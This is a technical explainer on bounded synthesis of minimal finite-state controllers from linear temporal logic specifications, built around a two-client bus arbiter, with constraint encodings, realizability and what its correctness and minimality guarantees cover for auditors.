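# Bounded synthesis for auditable AI controllers: its guarantees, and their limits when behaviour is learned

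## What does it mean to synthesise a controller from a temporal specification?

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formal statement of what it must do. An engineer writes the requirement in a logic, and an algorithm either returns a finite-state machine that meets it whatever inputs arrive, or shows that no such machine exists. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* lists hardware circuits, device drivers and robotics among the areas where the approach has worked. Bounded synthesis is the variant that looks for a machine with as few states as possible.

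A controller in this sense runs forever, reading inputs and setting outputs at every time step. Each input or output is a proposition, a named statement that is true or false at a given step, such as "client 1 is asking for the bus". Whatever sets the inputs, whether a user, a sensor or another program, is called the environment. Synthesis treats the environment as an opponent that may do anything the stated assumptions allow. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) defines a controller as a function from the history of inputs to an assignment of outputs, so an output can depend only on inputs that have already arrived. Each run of the controller with its environment produces a trace, the infinite sequence that records which propositions were true at each step.

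### Linear temporal logic and the arbiter

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating which traces are acceptable. It goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify programs. A formula combines propositions with the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with operators that refer to later steps. Four operators do most of the work:

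- $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\Box\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define "eventually" and "always", since $\Diamond\varphi$ abbreviates $\mathit{true}\;\mathcal{U}\,\varphi$ and $\Box\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. Many tools write the four operators as X, U, F and G. A specification is an LTL formula that the controller must satisfy for every possible input sequence.

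The usual teaching example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 requests the resource by setting $r_1$, and the arbiter grants it by setting $g_1$; client 2 has $r_2$ and $g_2$. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify the arbiter as the conjunction of three formulas:

$$\Box(\neg g_1 \lor \neg g_2) \qquad \text{(mutual exclusion)}$$
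$$\Box(r_1 \to \Diamond g_1) \qquad \text{(response 1)}$$
$$\Box(r_2 \to \Diamond g_2) \qquad \text{(response 2)}$$

The specification requires that at least one of the two grants be off at every step. Whenever client 1 is requesting, the arbiter must grant client 1 at that step or a later one. The same goes for client 2.

This specification requires little. The arbiter may issue grants that no client requested, and a single grant can answer a hundred earlier requests from the same client. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an arbiter that makes each client wait a million steps still satisfies the specification.

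Mutual exclusion and response are also different kinds of requirement. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined the difference. A safety property is a requirement where every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which nothing can repair the violation. Mutual exclusion is a safety property, because a single step with two grants breaks it, whatever follows. "Never pay the same invoice twice" is another. A liveness property is a requirement that no finite beginning can violate. The response formulas are liveness properties, because however long client 1 has waited, the grant may still come.

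Some requirements combine safety and liveness. "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" forbids $\varphi$ from failing before $\psi$ holds, which is safety, and requires $\psi$ to hold eventually, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction affects what monitoring can detect. Someone watching a running arbiter can catch a double grant when it happens, but can never establish by watching that a request will go unanswered forever. Adding a deadline makes the violation observable. "Grant within three steps of the request" is a safety property, because it is violated once three steps pass without a grant.

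### The machine

The synthesised controller is usually a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and the current input. Formally, it is a tuple $M = (S, s_0, \delta, \gamma)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states and $s_0$ is the initial state. The sets $I$ and $O$ contain the input and output propositions, and $2^I$ is the set of all combinations of inputs that could be true at one step. The transition function $\delta: S \times 2^I \to S$ gives the next state, and the output function $\gamma: S \times 2^I \to 2^O$ gives the outputs. The machine satisfies a specification if every trace it can produce does.

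One of the arbiters in Finkbeiner and Klein's notes has two states. It always grants somebody, starting with client 1, and switches when the other client asks:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | $r_2$ false | $g_1$ | $t_0$ |
| $t_0$ | $r_2$ true | $g_1$ | $t_1$ |
| $t_1$ | $r_1$ false | $g_2$ | $t_1$ |
| $t_1$ | $r_1$ true | $g_2$ | $t_0$ |

Suppose client 2 requests at the first step, nobody requests at the second, and both clients request at the third. The trace then begins $\{r_2, g_1\}, \{g_2\}, \{r_1, r_2, g_2\}$, and $g_1$ holds at the fourth step.

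 A reader can check a machine this small against the specification by hand. Each state grants exactly one client, so mutual exclusion holds. The machine grants a request in the same step if the client currently has the grant, and one step later if it doesn't.

For larger machines, nobody can do this by eye. Testing means running the machine on selected inputs for a finite time. A test can expose a double grant, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and no finite test can refute a response formula. Model checking exhaustively and automatically checks whether a given machine satisfies a given specification. It can cover infinitely many infinite traces because the machine has only finitely many states. The algorithm translates the negated specification into an automaton that recognises violations, runs it alongside the machine, and searches the resulting finite graph for an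 infinite path that violates the specification. If there is one, the engineer gets the offending trace as a counterexample. Testing and model checking both need an existing machine, whereas synthesis starts from the formula alone and must find a machine that satisfies it.

### Specifications that no controller can meet

Some temporal specifications have no controller that satisfies them. A specification is realizable if at least one finite-state controller satisfies it whatever the environment does, which is a much stronger condition than being free of contradiction.

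Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, illustrate the gap with a change to the arbiter. They add an input $a$, true whenever the resource is accessible, and forbid grants while it is false: $\Box(\neg a \to \neg g_1 \land \neg g_2)$. This formula is consistent with the two response formulas, since a trace in which $a$, $r_1$ and $g_1$ are true at every step satisfies all three. Yet no controller realizes them together. The environment wins by setting $r_1$ at the first step, making no further requests, and keeping $a$ false throughout. The arbiter must then either break the access rule by granting client 1 or leave the request unanswered.

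One repair is to weaken the guarantee, so that the arbiter has to issue a grant only once the resource becomes accessible. The other is to assume that the environment makes the resource accessible infinitely often, written $\Box\Diamond a$. The specification then has the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues based a class of comparatively tractable synthesis problems on implications between "infinitely often" conditions like this one.

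An assumption makes the guarantee conditional, and the kind of assumption determines how much of the guarantee is lost when it fails. If $a$ stays false forever, the arbiter may ignore client 1 and still count as correct. It still must not issue a grant while $a$ is false, because after any finite number of steps $a$ could start coming true, and the assumption would then hold on a trace with a forbidden grant in it. More is lost when a safety assumption fails. Suppose the specification assumed that client 1 never requests at two consecutive steps. The first time client 1 did so, the whole implication would become permanently true, and the controller could do anything afterwards, including issuing double grants.

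Realizability also depends on the type of machine. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives $\Box(r \leftrightarrow g)$, "grant exactly when there is a request", as an example that is realizable by a Mealy machine but not by a Moore machine, whose output depends on the state alone. A Moore machine has to set $g$ before it reads the current $r$, so the environment can always choose the opposite value. Even a Mealy machine cannot realize $\Box(g \leftrightarrow \bigcirc r)$, "grant exactly when a request comes at the next step", although every input sequence, once known in full, has an output sequence that satisfies the formula.

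### From Church's problem to the synthesis game

At a summer institute in 1957, Alonzo Church asked whether a circuit exists that meets a given logical condition on its input and output streams, and whether an algorithm can construct one. His paper appeared in print as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (Church, 1960). Büchi and Landweber answered yes to the second question in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967), and published the result in a journal in 1969. They treated the condition as an infinite game in which one player picks inputs and the other picks outputs. They proved that one player always has a winning strategy, and that a finite automaton can carry it out.

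Büchi and Landweber's report describes two procedures for finding a winning automaton. One lists all finite automata for both players and checks them in turn until one wins, which the theorem guarantees will happen eventually. Bounded synthesis descends from this idea but has a far better search method. Büchi and Landweber doubted that the computers of the time could carry out a significant part of either procedure. Part of the difficulty was the specification logic they inherited from Church's problem, which takes an enormous amount of computation to translate into automata. Translating LTL takes much less, and *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) took up the problem for LTL specifications.

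The game-based method that grew out of this work first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads a trace step by step, has exactly one possible next state at each step, and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Acceptance has to depend on the whole infinite trace, so each state is given a number, and the automaton accepts if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. This rule is called a parity condition. The algorithm then splits each step of the automaton into two moves, so that the environment picks the inputs and the controller picks the outputs. The controller wins if the automaton accepts the resulting trace. The algorithm computes all positions from which the controller can force a win, and the specification is realizable if the starting position is among them. In a parity game, the winner can choose every move from the current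 position alone, so a winning strategy is already a finite-state machine. Its states are the states of the automaton, and its outputs are the moves that the strategy picks.

Reusing the automaton's states is convenient, but it often makes the controller larger than necessary. The automaton must classify every possible trace correctly, including traces that a given controller would never produce, and the controller inherits the distinctions this requires. For one component of the AMBA bus controller, a standard industrial design for communication between blocks on a chip, Finkbeiner and Klein report 14 states from the game-based method and 7 from bounded synthesis. The game-based method nevertheless remains the general approach. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* still describes LTL synthesis as translation to a deterministic parity automaton followed by a two-player game, and offers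 a less computationally demanding method only for a restricted class of formulas.

### What an auditor may want

Many AI systems instead use a learned policy, usually a neural network, which is a rule for choosing actions fitted to data or rewards. Developers adjust its numerical parameters until it imitates the examples well or scores highly, and they do not have to write down a condition that every trace must meet. An agent that handles refunds might never have paid anyone twice in training, even though this does not follow from any formula.

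An auditor deciding whether to trust a controller, synthesised or learned, might want to read what its makers required of it. For the arbiter, this means reading three short formulas and judging whether they express what the owner of the bus intended. The auditor might also want to check that the controller meets the requirement. A model checker can do this without the auditor having to understand the machine. Or the auditor might want to understand the machine's behaviour: which state it is in, why it produced this output, and what it will do next.

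Synthesis helps a lot with checking but less with the other two. Kress-Gazit and Torfah stress that a synthesised controller is correct only relative to its specification. They also describe the output of synthesis tools as mostly unreadable, and give this as a common reason developers still prefer to write code by hand. Their example arbiter for the three formulas above serves client 1 first whenever both clients make requests at once. The formulas don't specify how to break ties, so the synthesis tool made that choice. An auditor who read the specification and confirmed the proof would still have to trace the machine itself to discover client 1's priority.

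## How does bounded synthesis find the implementation with the fewest states?

One way to find a smallest controller, which follows from Büchi and Landweber's first procedure, is to list all machines in order of size and check each in turn. But the list gets long quickly. An arbiter for two clients has four possible inputs and four possible outputs at each step, so there are 256 machines with one state, almost 17 million with two and about nine trillion with three.

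Bounded synthesis also starts with the smallest size, but it uses a general-purpose constraint solver instead of listing the machines. For a chosen number of states $n$, it builds a logical formula whose solutions describe exactly the correct machines of that size, and the solver looks for a solution. If there is none, $n$ goes up by one. *Bounded Synthesis* (Schewe and Finkbeiner, 2007) introduced the method, and the journal article *Bounded synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2012) gives a fuller account.

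The difficulty is that correctness concerns infinitely many infinite traces, while the solver needs a finite formula. Most of the construction deals with this.

### An automaton for violations

The algorithm begins by negating the specification. An arbiter trace violates the specification if both grants are on at some step, or if a request from one of the clients never gets an answer:

$$\Diamond(g_1 \land g_2)\;\lor\;\Diamond(r_1 \land \Box\neg g_1)\;\lor\;\Diamond(r_2 \land \Box\neg g_2)$$

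The algorithm then translates this formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, a finite graph that reads a trace step by step. At each step the automaton may have several possible next states, or none, so one trace can have many runs. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one run visits a marked set of states infinitely often. For the arbiter, four states are enough:

| From | Condition at this step | To |
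|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | any | $q_0$ |
| $q_0$ | $r_1$ on, $g_1$ off | $p_1$ |
| $p_1$ | $g_1$ off | $p_1$ |
| $q_0$ | $r_2$ on, $g_2$ off | $p_2$ |
| $p_2$ | $g_2$ off | $p_2$ |
| $q_0$ | both grants on | $d$ |
| $d$ | any | $d$ |

The automaton starts in $q_0$, and the marked states are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $d$. Suppose client 1 makes a request and gets no grant ($g_1$) at that step. One run stays in $q_0$, and another moves to $p_1$. If the grant arrives later, the run in $p_1$ has no next state and ends. If it never arrives, that run stays in $p_1$ forever and the automaton accepts the trace as a violation.

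In an automaton that accepts violations, the marked states are called "accepting". Schewe and Finkbeiner interpret the same graph instead as a universal co-Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if every run visits the marked states only finitely often. This automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the specification, so they call the marked states "rejecting", as this report does from here on.

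Using a nondeterministic automaton saves work compared with the game-based method. In the worst case, this automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, whereas the deterministic automaton required for the parity game is doubly exponentially larger.

### The product graph and its annotation

A candidate Mealy machine has states $S$, a transition function $\delta$ and an output function $\gamma$. The product graph combines this machine with the automaton. Its nodes are pairs $(s, q)$ of a machine state and an automaton state. An edge goes from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ if some input $i$ takes the machine from $s$ to $s'$ and the automaton can move from $q$ to $q'$ when it reads $i$ together with the output $\gamma(s,i)$. Each infinite path from the start $(s_0,q_0)$ therefore pairs one run of the machine with one run of the automaton. The machine is correct if and only if no such path visits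 rejecting states infinitely often.

An annotation turns this condition on infinite paths into a condition on single edges. It is a function $\lambda$ that gives each node either a natural number or the symbol $\bot$, which stands for "unreachable". The annotation is valid if it meets two conditions:

- The start has a number: $\lambda(s_0,q_0) \neq \bot$.
- If $\lambda(s,q)$ is a number and there is an edge from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$, then $\lambda(s',q')$ is also a number and $\lambda(s',q') \geq \lambda(s,q)$. If $q'$ is a rejecting state, the inequality is strict: $\lambda(s',q') > \lambda(s,q)$.

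The numbers never fall along an edge, and they rise whenever a path enters a rejecting state. *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) and *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) use this convention throughout. Finkbeiner and Klein use it in their definition, but their printed constraint raises the number on leaving a rejecting state. Either version works, because a loop through a rejecting state both enters and leaves it.

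Consider the arbiter that ignores all requests and alternates its grants. In state $t_0$ it grants client 1 and moves to $t_1$, and in $t_1$ it grants client 2 and moves back. The product graph has eight nodes, of which four are reachable:

| Node | $\lambda$ | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| $(t_0,q_0)$ | 0 | $(t_1,q_0)$ on any input; $(t_1,p_2)$ if $r_2$ is on |
| $(t_1,q_0)$ | 0 | $(t_0,q_0)$ on any input; $(t_0,p_1)$ if $r_1$ is on |
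| $(t_1,p_2)$ | 1 | none, because $g_2$ is on |
| $(t_0,p_1)$ | 1 | none, because $g_1$ is on |
| the other four | $\bot$ | |

The nodes where the automaton is in $q_0$ are numbered 0, and the nodes with a pending request are numbered 1. Checking the annotation means checking only four edges, because the two nodes with a pending request have no outgoing edges. The two edges between the $q_0$ nodes go from 0 to 0, which the second condition permits because $q_0$ is not rejecting. The two edges that enter a rejecting state go from 0 to 1.

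In the annotation, a 1 on $(t_1,p_2)$ means that a request from client 2 can go at most one step without a grant. Faymonville and colleagues use a slightly stricter arbiter specification, in which a grant counts only if it comes after the step of the request: $\Box(r_1 \to \bigcirc\Diamond g_1)$, and likewise for client 2. The same alternating machine satisfies it, but the annotation needs a 2, because a client that makes a request during its own turn must wait for its next turn.

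Every correct finite-state arbiter has a deadline for granting requests, even though the word "eventually" in the specification sets none. While a request is pending, the path keeps entering nodes of the form $(s,p_1)$ and the number rises each time, so no node can occur twice. With $n$ machine states there are only $n$ such nodes, so the grant must arrive within $n$ steps. An observer who knows $n$ can therefore detect a failure to respond while the machine is running, which they could not do from the specification alone.

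### Why a valid annotation exists exactly when the machine is correct

Schewe and Finkbeiner prove this with a short argument about loops.

If the machine is wrong, some infinite path from the start visits rejecting states infinitely often. The graph is finite, so the path returns to a rejecting node it has already visited, which gives a reachable loop. Around the loop the number never falls, and it rises on entering the rejecting node. That node's number would have to be greater than itself, so there is no valid annotation.

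Now suppose the machine is correct. No reachable loop contains a rejecting node, so a path from the start visits each rejecting node at most once. We annotate each reachable node with the largest number of rejecting nodes on any path from the start to it, counting the node itself, and every other node with $\bot$. Along any edge from a reachable node, this number never decreases, and it increases by at least one if the edge enters a rejecting node, so the annotation is valid.

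The second half of the proof also limits how large the numbers need to be. If the automaton has $|F|$ rejecting states, the product graph has at most $n \cdot |F|$ rejecting nodes, and no number has to exceed that count. For a two-state arbiter, the limit is 6. A solver can therefore store each number in a small, fixed number of bits.

### The constraint system

So far the machine was given. In synthesis it is unknown, and the solver has to find the machine and its annotation together. Faymonville and colleagues describe a direct encoding into propositional logic, for a SAT solver, which is a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. The encoding has four groups of variables:

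- $\tau_{s,i,s'}$ is true if input $i$ takes the machine from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $o_{s,i}$ is true if the machine turns output $o$ on in state $s$ under input $i$.
- $\lambda^{\mathbb{B}}_{s,q}$ is true if node $(s,q)$ has a number.
- $\lambda^{\#}_{s,q}$ is a group of bits that holds this number in binary.

For the arbiter with $n=2$, this comes to 16 transition variables, 16 output variables, 8 reachability variables and 24 bits for the annotation, or 64 in total.

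Two constraints are simple. The start must have a number, $\lambda^{\mathbb{B}}_{s_0,q_0}$, and every state must have at least one successor for every input, $\bigwedge_{s}\bigwedge_{i}\bigvee_{s'}\tau_{s,i,s'}$. The main constraint states that the annotation is valid:

$$\bigwedge_{s,q}\Big(\lambda^{\mathbb{B}}_{s,q} \to \bigwedge_{q',\,i}\Big(\delta_{s,q,i,q'} \to \bigwedge_{s'}\big(\tau_{s,i,s'} \to \lambda^{\mathbb{B}}_{s',q'} \land \lambda^{\#}_{s',q'} \rhd_{q'} \lambda^{\#}_{s,q}\big)\Big)\Big)$$

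Here $\rhd_{q'}$ means $>$ if $q'$ is rejecting and $\geq$ otherwise. The term $\delta_{s,q,i,q'}$ is a formula over the output variables that is true when the automaton can move from $q$ to $q'$ given the input $i$ and the machine's output in response. For the move from $q_0$ to $p_1$ under an input where client 1 makes a request, the formula is "$g_1$ is off in state $s$ under input $i$". The constraint requires that if a node has a number, and the automaton and the machine can both take a step, then the node they reach also has a number, one large enough to satisfy $\rhd_{q'}$.

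The solver may set several successors to true for the same state and input. The constraint covers all of them, so the tool can keep any one and drop the rest.

Finkbeiner and Klein state the theorem that, for an LTL formula $\varphi$ and a bound $n$, the constraint system is satisfiable if and only if some Mealy machine with $n$ states satisfies $\varphi$. This follows from the loop argument, because a solution is a machine with a valid annotation, and every correct machine has such an annotation.

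Practical tools use fewer numbers than this encoding suggests. A run that enters $d$ can never leave, so a tool can forbid $d$ altogether by requiring that no reachable node has both grants on. The state $q_0$ needs no number either, because no loop through $q_0$ passes a rejecting state. Only $p_1$ and $p_2$, which track unanswered requests, still need numbers. These counters handle liveness, and Ehlers notes in *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis* that safety properties in general need none.

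### One state is too few for the arbiter, and two are enough

With $n=1$, a Mealy machine can still react to its inputs. For example, it can grant one client's request when the other client isn't making one. But if both clients make a request at every step, the input and the state never change, so the machine repeats the same output forever.

If that output contains both grants, the product graph has a loop at $(s,d)$. If it lacks $g_1$, there is an edge from $(s,q_0)$ to $(s,p_1)$ and another from $(s,p_1)$ back to itself, and client 1 waits forever. The main constraint then includes

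$$\lambda^{\#}_{s,p_1} > \lambda^{\#}_{s,p_1}$$

which no number satisfies. An output that lacks $g_2$ fails in the same way at $(s,p_2)$. These cases cover every possible output, so the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, and this one answer rules out all 256 one-state machines.

With $n=2$, the alternating arbiter and the annotation in the table above satisfy every constraint. The request-sensitive arbiter from the previous section, which keeps granting one client until the other makes a request, also satisfies them with the same four numbers. The solver may return either machine or some other two-state solution, because the encoding does not favour machines that respond to requests.

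### Raising the bound

Each "unsatisfiable" answer proves that no correct machine with $n$ states exists. It also rules out smaller machines, because adding unreachable states to a correct machine leaves it correct. The search starts at $n=1$ and adds one state at a time, so the first satisfiable bound gives a machine with the fewest possible states.

The synthesis tool *BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2018) can raise the bound either linearly or exponentially. Exponential steps reach a large bound in fewer queries, but they can skip the minimum. If the bound doubles each time, and the search fails at 4 states and succeeds at 8, then 5, 6 or 7 states might have been enough. The machine it finds is still correct, but finding the smallest one requires a further search between the last two bounds.

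Finkbeiner and Schewe's own arbiter experiment shows what the queries cost. They gave the constraints to Yices, a solver, on a 2.6 GHz processor:

| States allowed | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | unsatisfiable | 0.05 |
| 5 | unsatisfiable | 0.28 |
| 6 | unsatisfiable | 1.53 |
| 7 | unsatisfiable | 35.99 |
| 8 | satisfiable | 7.53 |

The last failed query took the most computation. The solver needs only one working machine to succeed, but to show that seven states are too few, it must rule out every seven-state candidate. Much of the computation in bounded synthesis therefore goes into proving that no smaller machine works.

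The smallest implementation in this experiment has eight states, although a Mealy machine can implement the same arbiter specification with two. Finkbeiner and Schewe used a type of machine whose state has to record the most recent input, so four possible inputs and two alternating grants require eight states. They point out that remembering $k$ bits of input this way requires $2^k$ different successor states, and that attaching outputs to inputs differently can make the machine much smaller.

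### Specifications that no controller meets

If the specification is unrealizable, the constraints are unsatisfiable at every $n$, so raising the bound would never produce an answer. In principle, the search can stop at a size known to be sufficient for every realizable specification of a given length, but Dimitrova and colleagues describe this size as generally too large to be of practical use.

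BoSy instead runs a second search in parallel, for a winning strategy for the environment. In this search, the environment's machine reads the controller's outputs, sets the controller's inputs, and must satisfy the negated specification whatever the controller does. A Mealy controller sees the current input before it chooses its output, so the environment must choose that input first, and its strategy must be a Moore machine. Büchi and Landweber's theorem guarantees that either the controller or the environment has a finite-state winning strategy, so one of the two searches will succeed given enough time and memory.

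For the arbiter with the access input $a$ from the previous section, an environment with a single state wins by keeping $r_1$ true and $a$ false at every step. The search for an environment strategy therefore succeeds at its first bound, while the search for a controller would go on indefinitely.

An environment needs two states to defeat the specification $\Box(g \leftrightarrow \bigcirc r)$, "grant exactly when a request comes at the next step". One state makes a request and the other does not, and after each output the environment moves to the state that makes the controller's prediction wrong. One state is not enough because the controller could match an input that never changes. In both cases the engineer gets a small machine and can use it to see why the specification cannot be met.

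Dimitrova and colleagues handle unrealizable specifications differently, by letting the engineer mark some requirements as soft. A soft requirement $\Box\varphi$ can weaken to "$\varphi$ holds from some point on", then to "$\varphi$ holds infinitely often", and finally to nothing. They keep the constraints of bounded synthesis for the hard requirements and use a MaxSAT solver to satisfy them while maximising the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints. In one example, a restaurant robot should serve each of two tables one step after a request, but cannot be at both at once. Their scoring ranks a robot that meets each requirement infinitely often above one that always serves the first table on time and neglects the second.

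### Other ways to encode the search

The original encoding used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends Boolean satisfiability with theories such as integer arithmetic. It represents the unknown machine as a set of functions whose values the solver must find, and the annotation numbers as integers. The encoding is compact because one constraint per automaton transition covers all machine states. However, the SMT solver Yices could not decide the formulas in this form, so Finkbeiner and Schewe had to write out the constraints separately for each state.

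Engineers can extend the method by adding more constraints. For example, two separate processes might have to share the arbiter's work, each receiving only its own client's requests. Synthesis for this arrangement is undecidable without a bound on size, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Once the size is bounded, engineers only need to add constraints that make each process react identically to histories it cannot distinguish. Yices found a solution with eight global states in 78 seconds.

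The SAT encoding has a different weakness, which is that it needs separate variables for every combination of inputs. Two clients give 4 combinations, and ten give 1,024. BoSy's preferred encoding avoids this with quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), in which "for all" and "there exists" can apply to Boolean variables. The quantifiers come in this order:

$$\exists\,\text{annotation}\;\;\forall\,\text{inputs}\;\;\exists\,\text{transitions and outputs}$$

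The annotation comes first in the formula, so the same numbers must work for every input. The transitions and outputs come last, so they may depend on the input, as they should in a Mealy machine. To extract a controller, BoSy first solves the whole formula and keeps the annotation. It then fixes that annotation and solves the rest again with a solver that returns the transitions and outputs as a circuit.

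QBF outperformed SAT overall in Faymonville and colleagues' comparison. On a simple arbiter benchmark that scales with the number of clients, the SAT encoding settled realizability for up to seven clients in a total of 1,009 seconds, while the QBF encoding reached eight in under 3 seconds. The QBF encoding also tended to give smaller circuits. They also tried encodings that treat the machine's states symbolically too. These encodings are shorter, but the available solvers performed poorly on them, and the version with both states and inputs symbolic got no further than three clients.

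Lazy synthesis adds the constraints gradually instead of generating them all at the start. *Lazy Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Jacobs, 2012) describes a loop in which a solver proposes a machine that satisfies the constraints so far, a checker looks for reachable errors in it, and the algorithm adds constraints that exclude those errors. For the arbiter, the first proposal might be a machine that never grants anything. The checker would find a client waiting forever, and the next proposal would have to avoid that failure. The loop ends when the checker finds no error.

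A search that uses incomplete constraints can still find the implementation with the fewest states. If part of the constraint system is unsatisfiable for $n$ states, so is the full system, so an algorithm that raises $n$ only after such a failure cannot skip a smaller solution. For the AMBA bus arbiter, Finkbeiner and Jacobs report significantly smaller implementations than those from the earlier approach, which considered the full specification from the start.

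### Bounding visits instead of states

Some bounded synthesis tools, such as Acacia+ and Unbeast, place no limit on the number of machine states. Instead, they set a limit $c$ on the number of times any run of the automaton may visit rejecting states. They track all runs at once, recording for each automaton state the largest number of rejecting visits on any run currently in that state. The controller loses as soon as a count exceeds $c$. Since every loss happens after finitely many steps, the result is a safety game, which is much simpler to solve than a parity game.

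In the arbiter with $c=1$, a request may go one step without a grant. If both clients had already waited a step, the controller would have to grant both at once, so it must prevent that position. It can do so by always granting the waiting client, or client 1 if nobody is waiting. If both clients make requests at every step, the game starts with nobody waiting, then alternates between client 2 waiting and client 1 waiting. A controller that uses these three game positions as its states has one more state than necessary.

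Merging states afterwards can shrink such a controller, but only as far as the game solver's chosen strategy allows. The method doesn't prove that no smaller machine exists, because it doesn't check whether a machine with a given number of states exists. The two bounds can also differ widely. A specification made up only of safety properties may need no rejecting visits and still require a machine with a thousand states. Ehlers reports that the necessary $c$ is often much smaller than the number of states in the smallest implementation, which is a large part of why these tools are fast.

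Faymonville and colleagues found that Acacia+ produced significantly larger circuits than BoSy's QBF encoding. They explain that Acacia+'s strategies may depend on the current state of the specification automaton. According to *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019), by 2018 BoSy used both methods, bounding the visits to rejecting states when it only had to decide whether a specification was realizable, and using the QBF encoding with a bound on machine states when it had to construct the controller.

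## What does the minimality guarantee promise, and what does it leave open?

When bounded synthesis finds a machine with $n$ states after failing at $n-1$, it has shown that the machine is correct and that no correct machine is smaller. The second claim holds only for the given formula, division of the propositions into inputs and outputs, and type of machine. Faymonville and colleagues' tool BoSy takes these three items as its input, and changing any of them can change the minimum number of states.

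Whether a controller exists, and how many states it needs, depends on which signals are inputs and which are outputs. The formula $\Box(g \leftrightarrow \bigcirc r)$ has no controller if $r$ is an input and $g$ an output. If $g$ is the input and $r$ the output, two states are enough, because the machine only has to store the last value of $g$ and output it as $r$ one step later. If both are outputs, one state is enough, because the machine can leave both off forever.

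The machine type matters just as much. The arbiter in Finkbeiner and Schewe's experiment needed eight states only because each state had to record the latest input. In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, Randour (2025) gives an example where the number of states has no upper limit. A controller must repeatedly take one action $N$ times and then another action once. A Mealy machine needs $N+1$ states for this, one for each value of the count, whereas a machine with a built-in integer variable needs only that variable to keep count. Randour attributes the difference to the lack of data structures in Mealy machines.

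Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form does not change the minimum machine size, because correctness depends only on which traces the formula allows. But some translations also add outputs. *CTL\* synthesis via LTL synthesis* (2017) translates specifications into LTL from a richer logic, which can require that a certain kind of run exists. The translated formula requires the machine to identify such a run through extra outputs, which forces the run to leave a state in the same direction on every visit. The smallest machine for the translation can therefore be larger than the smallest for the original.

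### Evidence for correctness and for minimality

To check correctness, an independent checker needs the specification and the machine. A model checker builds its own automaton for violations, so it doesn't have to rely on the synthesis tool. Alternatively, the checker can take the annotation from the tool and check it edge by edge. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016), which discusses the yearly contest between synthesis tools, says it would help if the tools supplied a ranking function, because constructing one is essentially the hardest part of verifying a liveness property. The annotation is a ranking function, and in bounded synthesis the solver has already found it, which is a reason to prefer checking the annotation.

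Checking minimality requires a proof that the constraints for $n-1$ states are unsatisfiable. One proof is enough, since it also rules out all smaller machines. SAT solvers can produce a step-by-step proof of unsatisfiability, which a separate and much simpler program can verify.

This proof is about the constraints, so anyone who checks it must also trust the translation from the specification to the constraints. If a bug produces an automaton that misses some violations, the tool may return an incorrect machine, but an independent model checker will catch it. If the automaton instead treats some harmless traces as violations, the constraints exclude some correct machines, and the tool may wrongly conclude that $n-1$ states are too few. It then returns a machine that is correct but larger than necessary, and model checking will not reveal the error. Capping the annotation numbers too low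 can have the same effect, because the solver then rejects correct machines whose annotations need larger numbers.

If the query for $n-1$ states times out, the machine with $n$ states hasn't been proved minimal, but it still satisfies the specification.

### An arbiter that has to listen to its clients

The smallest machine that satisfies the original arbiter specification has only two states, because the specification allows grants that nobody requested and the machine can just alternate between grants. Finkbeiner and Klein accept that this smallest arbiter may not be the best one for a real application.

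Suppose the engineer wants a grant only when there is an open request. This takes one more formula for each client. It uses "weak until", written $\varphi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi$, which is like "until" except that $\psi$ may never happen, in which case $\varphi$ must hold forever:

$$(\neg g_i\,\mathcal{W}\,r_i)\;\land\;\Box\big(g_i \to \bigcirc(\neg g_i\,\mathcal{W}\,r_i)\big)$$

The first part forbids a grant to client $i$ before its first request. The second part starts the same prohibition again after every grant. Together with mutual exclusion and the two response formulas, this raises the minimum to three states:

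| State | Requests at this step | Grant | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | none | none | nothing pending |
| nothing pending | client 1 only | $g_1$ | nothing pending |
| nothing pending | client 2 only | $g_2$ | nothing pending |
| nothing pending | both | $g_1$ | client 2 pending |
| client 1 pending | $r_2$ off | $g_1$ | nothing pending |
| client 1 pending | $r_2$ on | $g_1$ | client 2 pending |
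| client 2 pending | $r_1$ off | $g_2$ | nothing pending |
| client 2 pending | $r_1$ on | $g_2$ | client 1 pending |

A client is pending if it made a request at some step and has had no grant at that step or since. The machine never makes a client wait more than one step.

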